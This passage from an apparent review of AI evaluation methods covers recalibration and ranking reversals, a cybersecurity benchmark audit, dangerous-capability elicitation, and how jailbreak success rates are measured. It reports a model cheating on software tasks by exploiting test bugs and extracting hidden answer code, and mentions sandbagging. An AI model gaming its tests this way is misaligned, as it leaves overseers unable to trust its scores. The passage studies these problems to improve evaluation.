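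The reversal was larger on satellite images, where the task was to identify one of 62 kinds of building or land use. Raw log loss was lowest after two epochs, at 1.58, and rose to 2.83 by epoch 50. After the transforms, the early networks scored 1.49 and the late ones 1.31.

According to Ranjan and colleagues, this happens because late in training a network is still learning general patterns from correctly labelled examples while it memorises the wrong labels. Its predictions flipped from one epoch to the next about twice as often on mislabelled examples as on correctly labelled ones, so averaging cancels much of the memorised error and keeps the general patterns. When the labels in the first experiment were clean, the two ways of choosing an epoch gave almost the same final error, 8.30% and 8.24%. Ranjan and colleagues also expect little difference when there is enough training data for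 the raw model to keep improving.

The language model LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern when it was trained to follow instructions on about 8,850 chats. Between the first and second epochs, the raw models got worse at predicting the next token while the transformed ones got better. The raw error was 32.8%. The transforms reduced it to 30.2% when the epoch was chosen by raw scores and to 28.9% when it was chosen by transformed scores. The effect on exam questions was much smaller. Weight averaging and temperature scaling raised the MMLU score from 46.6% to 47.0%, even when the epoch was chosen by transformed scores.

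Most of these reversals involve building a new system. An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times the computation of any one of them to run. Weight averaging produces a single network with parameters that no training run reached. A developer can choose to do either, but an evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model cannot. Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of an existing system without changing which answer is most probable, so all the reversals in error rate must come from the other two transforms.

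Temperature scaling alone reversed some rankings by log loss. On the satellite images, Ranjan and colleagues compared networks trained with a constant step size to networks trained with a shrinking step size. At epoch 50, the ranking of the two kinds by log loss reversed once each had its own temperature.

### Calibration error before and after scaling

A large collection of models makes it easier to judge how often temperature scaling reorders them. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured 117,702 image classifiers, made by training 39,234 network designs on three image datasets. For 6,466 of the designs, they ranked the networks by calibration error before and after temperature scaling and compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A value of 1 means the rankings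 are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

The correlation was close to zero, so a network that was better calibrated than another before scaling had little more than an even chance of still being better calibrated afterwards. Tao and colleagues found similar results on the other two image sets, among the 1,000 most accurate networks, and among 11 vision transformers, a newer type of network.

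Part of this reshuffling is probably measurement noise. Measured calibration error depends on how many confidence groups, or bins, the evaluator uses, especially after scaling, when the true errors are small. With 500 bins, the measured error after scaling was about five times as high as with few bins, and the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the one from 100 bins. The test had about 8,000 photographs, so each of the 500 bins held 16 on average. For a network that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 16 photographs has a standard error of 7.5 points, which is larger than most of the differences the bins are used to detect.

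Tao and colleagues recommend comparing scaled networks over a range of bin counts. Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, so they don't depend on that choice. With either approach, a ranking by raw calibration error is of very little use for predicting which network would be best calibrated after adjusting a single number.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The most thorough evidence on rankings for current language models comes from Berriche and colleagues' September 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. They tested 10 models on eight benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Two models were commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general models with open weights, and four were open models specialised for cybersecurity.

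A search for settings that change a score without changing the model's ability found 15 kinds of failure. Every benchmark examined had at least two.

| Stage | Failure | Largest effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Narrow range of questions | Over 95% of one type | Check of the questions |
| Data | Wrong answer key | 238 errors among 998 suspect answers | Check of the key |
| Prompt | Model copies a placeholder or returns nothing | 90.9 points below other models | Stored outputs |
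| Prompt | Instruction conflicts with the question | One letter given on 33% of multiple-answer questions | Stored outputs |
| Prompt | Template does not suit the model | 48 points below other models | Stored outputs |
| Inference | Stop signal cuts off the reply | 85.9 points | New outputs |
| Inference | Reply limit too low | 81.1 points | New outputs |
| Inference | Sampling settings differ from the paper | 40 points | New outputs |
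| Extraction | Extractors disagree | 79.7 points | Re-scoring |
| Extraction | Unreadable replies dropped | 99.8 points | Re-scoring |
| Extraction | One benchmark counts errors, another successes | 5 ranks | Re-scoring |
| Extraction | Style of prompt moves the answer | 40 points | New outputs |
| Aggregation | Option-probability or generated-answer scoring | 40.9 points | Separate runs |
| Aggregation | Partial credit for related answers | 30 points | Re-scoring |
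| Aggregation | Scores with different denominators compared | 90.5 points | Re-scoring |

On identical outputs, the choice of credit rule changed scores by at most 30 points. Berriche and colleagues report an effect of up to 70 points, but they compare Llama-3.3's lenient score on one benchmark with its strict score on another, which has different questions.

Some of the failures come from the evaluation setup rather than the model. One benchmark limited replies to five tokens, below the minimum GPT-5.4's server accepts, so the server rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation software stored the error messages as replies, found an occasional letter from A to D in them, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

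Asked to name the type of software weakness behind each reported vulnerability, Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies in 1,000, both correct. The benchmark's own rule drops unreadable replies, which gives Gemma-4 a score of 100.0% and first place among the 10 models. If all questions are counted, it scores 0.2% and comes last. Neither score is close to what the model could do. Many of its replies were a single number repeated over and over, and when Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardised settings, it scored 70.9%.

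### What re-scoring can repair

RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, shows what an evaluator can do without rerunning the models. Its software applies three extraction rules to each reply. One requires the whole reply to match the answer, another requires the reply to begin with it, and the third uses a pattern to search for it. The last column of the table gives the average task score after Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, generated new outputs and had a language model extract and grade the answers.

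| Model | Whole reply matches | Reply begins with answer | Pattern search | New outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 84.7 |

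Foundation-Sec beats RedSage-Qwen3 by 68 points under the first rule and trails it by 7 under the second. A better extractor was enough to recover answers from RedSage-Qwen3 and Primus-Merged, which usually gave the letter first and then kept writing. Gemma-4 and GPT-OSS required new outputs because their old replies often contained no answer. Re-scoring only the stored outputs would still place both far below Foundation-Sec, although both beat it by more than nine points with new outputs.

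Scoring models by their option probabilities gives yet another ranking. On the original generated replies, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7%. When Berriche and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters instead, Gemma-4 led by 86.6% to 59.2%. With standardised settings, the generated answers nearly tied, at 86.9% for Qwen3.6 and 87.3% for Gemma-4. Gemma-4's low score had therefore come from the original setup, and its option probabilities were a better measure of its knowledge. For Qwen3.6, the generated answers were the better measure, probably because it is trained to reason before giving a letter. Using either the original replies or the option probabilities for both models would have greatly underestimated one of them.

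### Rankings after standardisation

The standardised evaluation fixed nine settings, including the prompt format and the denominator, and kept the original questions and answer keys. Of the 10 models, all except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

The table compares rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The middle column is for changed prompts and inference settings with the same simple extraction rule. The last column is for the same outputs as the middle one, but with the language-model judge in place of that rule.

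| Benchmark | Original and standardised | New outputs only | New extraction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU computer security | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On five of the eight benchmarks, generating new outputs changed the ranking of models more than changing the extractor did. This comparison probably understates the effect of extraction, because Berriche and colleagues changed the extractor only after the new settings had made most replies readable. On the old RedSage-Bench outputs, changing the extractor alone shifted one model's score by 75 points.

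On the MMLU questions, the original ranking nearly reversed. Primus-Nemotron, a specialised model, fell from first place with 87% to eighth with 76%, while Gemma-4 rose from eighth with 59% to a tie for first with 90%. All four specialised models fell at least three places. A company that chose a specialised model based on the original ranking would have paid for an advantage that came from the settings.

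The "original" ranking here is based on generated answers, although the official MMLU method compares option probabilities, which are not available for the two commercial models. For the eight open models, the audit's figures allow the same comparison with the official method, and the correlation is about −0.6, so the use of generated answers does not explain the reversal. But the test has only 100 questions, which makes each score uncertain by about 7.5 points either way and the exact ranks unreliable.

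Standardising also narrowed the range of scores. On CyberMetric, the original scores ran from 1.0% to 96.8%, and the new ones from 85.2% to 96.2%. Most of the original spread reflected whether a model's replies were readable. The remaining differences in knowledge are small enough that minor choices can still change the order of the mid-ranked models.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models being tested, so Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the same outputs, except its own. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts and ranked the nine models almost identically, both placing GPT-5.4 first. People checked 120 of the most difficult verdicts and upheld 94% of them. The judge therefore introduced little error, but the standardised ranking still depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently, such as giving no partial credit.

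### Three rules for a fair comparison

An evaluator can try to treat models equally in at least three ways, and each can produce a different winner.

Scoring every system as shipped means leaving its output alone and using the settings its developer recommends. This favours models whose developers have already trained them to follow formats and state sensible confidences. It is useful to customers who will use the product without adjusting it. The rule does not excuse mistakes by the evaluator. GPT-5.4's result of 0.3% came from such a mistake, so it does not measure the product as shipped.

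Under the second rule, the evaluator applies one fixed transform to every system. This comparison is easy to repeat and is the right one for a company whose software already reads answers in a fixed way. But it favours models whose usual behaviour or defects happen to suit the transform. For example, RedSage-Bench's strictest rule put Foundation-Sec far ahead of RedSage-Qwen3.

Fitting the same kind of transform separately to each model does not remove this problem. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares recalibration methods on the stated confidences of 11 small models. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, Gemma3-1B had a raw calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Temperature scaling cannot bring a confidence below 50%, so a model that is right about 24% of the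 time is left with an error of about 0.26. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the best temperature was at the limit of the search range, 100 or more. Requiring temperature scaling for every model would therefore count against those that are confident and usually wrong. Platt scaling removes that disadvantage, but for models with under two billion parameters AUROC stayed near 0.5, which means their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

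The third rule gives each system the best transform that the evaluator can find within an equal budget. Comparing models by calibrated log-likelihood is a narrow version of this, in which only temperature is adjusted. The third rule favours models with large but simple defects, such as a badly placed threshold, and it suits a developer who will do some engineering before release.

The budget has to cover everything that could give one model an advantage, including the number of held-out labels, the number of settings tried and the computation for each answer. Suppose an evaluator tries 60 settings on a favourite model and three on its rival, and reports the best score of each on the same 1,000 questions. By the bound from the previous section, luck in choosing settings could raise the favourite's score by as much as 4.5 points on average, and the rival's by as much as 2.3. Choosing the settings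 on separate questions would remove that luck, but the evaluator would still have had 57 more chances to find a setting that really improves the favourite.

Even when every model gets the same 200 labels, those labels can produce a better correction for an open model, because many commercial models hide their logits. One remedy is to allow only transforms that work on every system compared. This makes the comparison fairer but understates what a user could get from the open models.

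NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, doesn't settle which rule to prefer, because interpreting results is outside its scope. Sometimes the choice of rule doesn't affect which models lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places on RedSage-Bench under all three extraction rules and with the new outputs, so a buyer can trust that they lead. Their order changed with the rule, but the gap between them was never more than about a point.

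### Reporting both scores

Publishing raw and transformed scores side by side lets readers use whichever fits their purpose. Evaluators should report the difference for each model, because an average would hide the unequal gains that cause reversals. Readers also need to know whether a reversal could be due to chance. To test this, Berriche and colleagues drew 5,000 random resamples of the questions and re-ranked all the models on each one. All 35 shifts of three or more places kept their direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. This test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for variation between repeated runs of a model.

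When some replies are unreadable, it is enough to report how many questions were asked, how many replies could be read and how many answers were right. For Gemma-4, these counts were 1,000, 2 and 2. Readers can then calculate the score as a share of questions asked (0.2%) or of replies read (100%). Having so few readable replies is also a sign that the test has failed.

The record for a fitted transform should include the fitted parameters, the number and source of the labels, and how many other transforms the evaluator tried. A fitted temperature of 1.2 means the model needed little correction, but one at the edge of the search range means the method has probably failed, even if the calibration error looks better.

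*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the widely used HELM benchmark, evaluates a model's confidence by calibration error and selective accuracy. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the answers about which the model is most confident. For a fixed share of answers, strictly increasing recalibration changes only the calibration error, so publishing both measures lets readers see how much of a model's problem a simple rescaling could fix.

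*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports calibration error before and after temperature scaling, along with a measure of selective accuracy. It reports the Brier score only after scaling, so readers can't see how much scaling changed it. GPT-4's stated confidences were better calibrated than its token probabilities both before and after scaling, which makes that conclusion more convincing than either result alone.

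*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a fuller example. It uses the spread of a model's token probabilities to predict whether its answers to 790 questions are right. Under five-fold cross-validation, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021. But the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, and AUROC was 0.599. Together, these figures show that the signal was weak and that recalibration mostly made the predicted probabilities reflect that weakness.

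Berriche and colleagues propose a "pipeline card" for every task, readable by both people and software. It lists the exact prompt, the inference settings, the extraction code or judge, the treatment of unreadable replies and the known weak points. Such a card would have helped in their own study, where 44 of the 72 settings they tried to reconstruct for the eight benchmarks were missing from the documentation or contradicted by the released code. They also recommend keeping the raw outputs for re-scoring. Re-scoring can't fix broken replies, as Gemma-4 and GPT-OSS show, so the card has to be complete enough for someone to generate new ones.

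The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so the draft would not oblige a developer to publish a raw score beside a corrected one.

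## Scores for dangerous capabilities

A company choosing between models mainly needs to know which one is better, but a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help a determined person carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore try to measure the model at its best. They call this elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training.

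### Why a default score cannot rule out a capability

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the test. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.3% in the cybersecurity audit because its server rejected the reply limit. Such a mistake misleads buyers on a leaderboard, and in a safety evaluation it would make a capable model look harmless.

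The two possible errors also have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, M the cost of releasing it without precautions if it does, and F the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Precautions are worth taking when pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If M is 19 times F, the developer should take precautions whenever the probability of the capability is above 5%. Going without them is justified only if testing shows that the capability is very unlikely, and a few failed attempts rarely show that. A model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

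A determined attacker can also fix much of what lowers a default score. A person can read an answer in any format, attach ordinary software tools, and rerun a failed attack, since it is usually obvious when one has worked. An attacker can also combine models, as when Qwen3-8B read R1-Llama-8B's replies. The score in that case measured the pair, but a claim about what people could do with one model has to include such pairs. Evaluators should therefore count this kind of manufactured competence, but not help that an attacker would not have, such as a hint taken from the answer key.

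### What the EU Code requires and what evaluators report

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces for such models from 2 August 2026.

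Under the Code, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of under-elicitation, where the test fails to bring out what the model can do, and of deception by the model, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). The elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could manage, and must also match the tools and software the model is likely to have in normal use.

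The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also says that evaluators should, where appropriate, get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its logits and written reasoning. They need enough time, with 20 business days given as an example for most methods, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the estimate of the model's capabilities. A refusal in a capability test therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

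The Code does not set the number of attempts, the token limit or the success rate that counts as having a capability, so readers depend on evaluators to report these settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation rules. The measures it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and best-of-five scoring (pass@5) in chemical and biological tests.

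The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states some of these settings alongside its results. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The estimate is for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The same models could have longer horizons with a larger limit or a lower success rate.

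Reports can also mix different kinds of score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's model, gives an average success rate of 59% on multi-stage attack scenarios, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks (91%) at least once. The 91% is not comparable with the 59% because it is a best-of-k score rather than an average success rate.

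### Twelve successes in twelve attempts

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. These ten runs could be scored as 30% for complete attacks or 69% for steps, and they also show that the model can complete the attack at least once. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to rank the two models.

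The institute then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on the hardest so far. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its success rate is 100% if the stopped run is left out and 92% if it is counted as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable here because the fault had nothing to do with the model.

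Several conditions affect what the 12 out of 12 means:

| Condition | In the test | Compared with attacking a real company through the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Disabled | Easier |
| Security team watching the network | None | Easier |
| Starting access | More than intended, because of a setup error | Easier, unless the attacker already has inside access |
| Deliberately planted weaknesses | None | About the same |
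| Human help for the model | None | Harder, since an attacker could step in |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) shows that the model itself has the skills to take over the test network without help. The paper rightly concludes that this doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, which would deter few attackers.

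The setup error is the hardest condition to weigh because its effect depends on which step the extra access lets the model skip. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 30% of attempts. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the model succeeds at each about 96% of the time, and skipping one raises the overall rate only to 31%. If all the failures come from one step, skipping that step raises the rate to 100%. An evaluator can find out whether the extra access mattered by rerunning the test with the intended access, or by checking in the logs whether the model relied on it.

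The error matters less when comparing models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the head start cannot explain why the two newer models succeeded.

### When the model exploits the scorer

Better elicitation can't fix a test that gives credit for the wrong thing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when testing GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

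METR's main score is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

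The gap is so large partly because the model cheated on some of the most informative tasks. On several long tasks it cheated in every run, so discarding those runs left no data. Its success rate on each of these tasks is therefore 0% or 100%, depending only on whether cheating runs count as failures or successes.

The scoring rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other models, so it would gain the most from a rule that counted cheating as success.

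Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the claim is that the model can do the work as instructed. For a safety claim, this rule can make a model seem safer than it is, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. Changing the instructions may also help, as METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. Runs where the model cheats should also be counted separately, because finding a loophole is a skill, and a relevant one in a cyber evaluation.

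METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

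### Why a risk threshold needs the level

A judge can rank replies in roughly the right order and still give them the wrong scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. It measured each model's knowledge, how well the model resists five rounds of escalating requests (defence), and how usable its content is when it complies (harm). GPT-4o-mini judged defence and harm, scoring each out of 100. A higher score means a safer model on defence but more dangerous content on harm.

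Three experts then scored 50 defence transcripts and 50 harm replies without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. They agreed closely with each other but not with the judge:

| Measure | Experts' mean | Judge's mean | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 58.7 | 82.5 | 0.78 |
| Harm | 42.0 | 60.4 | 0.63 |

The judge scored defence 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which makes models look safer, and harm 18.4 points higher, which makes them look more dangerous. If a regulator required a defence score of at least 70, the average transcript would pass on the judge's score and fail on the experts'. With a harm limit of 50, it would fail on the judge's score and pass on the experts'.

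Subtracting 23.8 from every defence score would not solve the problem, because the gap was 17 points on transcripts the judge labelled safe, 31 on those it labelled borderline and 40 on those it labelled unsafe. The judge was therefore least accurate on the unsafe transcripts, where accuracy mattered most. For harm, Jin and colleagues also tried isotonic regression on the experts' scores, which lowered the models' average severity from 69–78 to 52–56 but kept their ranking similar (correlation 0.92).

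Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. Their evidence for the ranking is much better for defence than for harm. On defence, the models' scores span 39 points, and five other judges together produced almost the same order. On harm, the scores fall within a 9-point range. GPT-4o-mini scored harm replies from GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. A bias of that size could reorder much of the harm ranking. The experts' 50 harm replies, spread over up to 12 models, are too few to settle the order.

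Developers define risk thresholds as levels of ability, so a ranking alone cannot show whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't establish whether it meets this standard. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level and strengthened its safeguards. By the cost argument, this is the right response when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

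A ranking can be enough when it includes a model whose risk is already known. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* exempts a new model from some duties if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and raises no other concerns. But in most cases someone first had to establish that the reference model's risk was acceptable, which requires an absolute level, not just a ranking. Both models must also be elicited equally well, or a poorly elicited new model could pass by mistake.

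The same distinction applies to trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling rate of time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because a consistent error in the human times shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion. The trend is therefore more reliable for forecasting than a limit set in hours is for regulation.

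### Which help is realistic

Some critics object that heavy elicitation overstates risk, because few attackers have an unrestricted model and a team of specialists to get the most out of it. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), raises a related doubt, cautioning that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its cyber ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

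These doubts are mostly about how easy the target is, not how much help the model gets. Adding defenders to the range addresses that directly. An evaluator should not try to compensate for an easy target by giving the model less help, because nobody knows how large either error is, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

How much help is realistic depends on the attacker. Almost anyone can use retries and ordinary tools. Further training requires access to the model's weights or a training service, so it belongs in scenarios with a skilled group or an openly released model. Extra starting access is realistic only if the scenario involves an insider or an earlier break-in.

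Testing without safeguards is realistic because people can use models with weaker safeguards or none. Some users get a less restricted model legitimately. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered vetted security workers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that is more permissive about cyber tasks. Others may get past the safeguards or steal the model. Users of openly released models can also remove the safeguards, and these models catch up with the leading ones. The AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and less far behind in later tests, though it warns that they may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. A score measured without safeguards is therefore partly a forecast of what will soon be available without restrictions.

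### Reporting a range from default to elicited

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single level of help by reporting scores at several. FUSE does this for one condition, how it counts empty replies. Some models' services returned nothing to certain requests, probably because a separate filter had blocked the reply. Jin and colleagues calculate expected harm as the share of requests that get a compliant reply, multiplied by the average severity of those replies. They calculate it once counting empty replies as safe, and again assuming that without the filter those replies would have been as harmful as the model's average compliant reply.

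| Model | Empty replies | Expected harm, silence counted as safe | Expected harm, silence filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.5% | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

As deployed, Claude Opus 4.8 looks less harmful than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it looks more harmful once scores are estimated for the replies its filter blocked. The width of the range shows how much a model's good score depends on the filter, which a provider can switch off or an attacker may get around. The higher figures are estimates because nobody saw the blocked replies, and the model might have refused some of those requests itself. Measuring the upper end properly requires access to the model without the filter. The judge's scores also tend to be too high, so the table is better evidence for the width of each range than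 for the level of harm.

An evaluator can run the same capability test several times, adding one kind of help at each stage. Suppose a model solves 1 task out of 20 in its public version, 7 with safeguards off, 12 with tools and a larger token limit as well, and 15 when it also gets five attempts per task. The scores range from 5% to 75%, and the intermediate scores show which protections matter. If this model's safeguards fail, an attacker with no special skill can get it to solve 7 tasks instead of 1. The order of the stages affects how much each seems to contribute, since tools may add little while the model is still refusing.

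The two ends of such a range describe different conditions, and each has its own sampling error, so the range is not a confidence interval. With 20 tasks, the measured 5% is compatible with a true rate above 20%.

The lower end has to come from real runs of the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards. Multiplying the remaining 8.5% by the 100% success rate on Zero Energy would not give the risk from the public model, because an attack involves many requests, any of which the model might refuse, and an attacker can rephrase each one and try again.

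## Scores for refusals, jailbreak resistance and honesty about uncertainty

Tests of conduct measure how a system behaves when people use it, rather than what a person could get out of the model with effort, as capability tests do. They check whether the system refuses a harmful request, keeps refusing under pressure, and admits when it does not know something. A conduct score should therefore normally come from the output that users receive.

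Suppose a model gives usable instructions in reply to 10 of 100 dangerous requests, and the evaluator's software deletes those instructions before a judge reads the replies. The model gets a perfect score, but anyone who makes the same requests still gets the instructions.

The replies users receive also depend on the software around the model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in *Who Judges the Judges?* on 9,415 risky Chinese-language queries, most of them written to get past a model's defences. With external filters switched off, between 11% and 28% of the replies were unsafe. Those figures describe the models alone, which anyone can run without a filter. A company that adds a filter would have to repeat the test with the filter on.

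### What an attack success rate estimates

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Evaluators usually summarise jailbreak resistance with an attack success rate, and developers compare these rates to argue that one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unsound.

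They treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the evaluator has to define. The definition covers what counts as success, which harmful requests the test represents, the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources, and how to combine attempts. The rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack met its goal, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and one request may involve many attempts.

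Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody would compare two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Yet one published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, based on 392 replies per request for the new method and one for the old. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%.

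This is best-of-k scoring applied to attacks. In a smaller invented case, where each attempt succeeds independently 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%

This calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. An average of 2% can also hide large differences between requests:

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | Any of 50 attempts |
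|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 100% for one request in 50, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% |

An evaluator therefore can't convert a published one-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of these differences in two Llama 2 models. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% across most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the sampling became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

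Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of some jailbreak methods. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best method in an earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new method should at least beat plain repetition.

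Whether the one-attempt or the 50-attempt rate is appropriate depends on whether the claim is about someone who asks once or someone who keeps trying. For someone who keeps trying, the rate also depends on the product's limits. If a provider reliably blocks a user after five attempts, the 64% in the invented case falls to 10%. The score should include that reduction because attackers face the same limit in practice, though an attacker with several accounts would get more attempts.

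### Errors by the judge and in the requests

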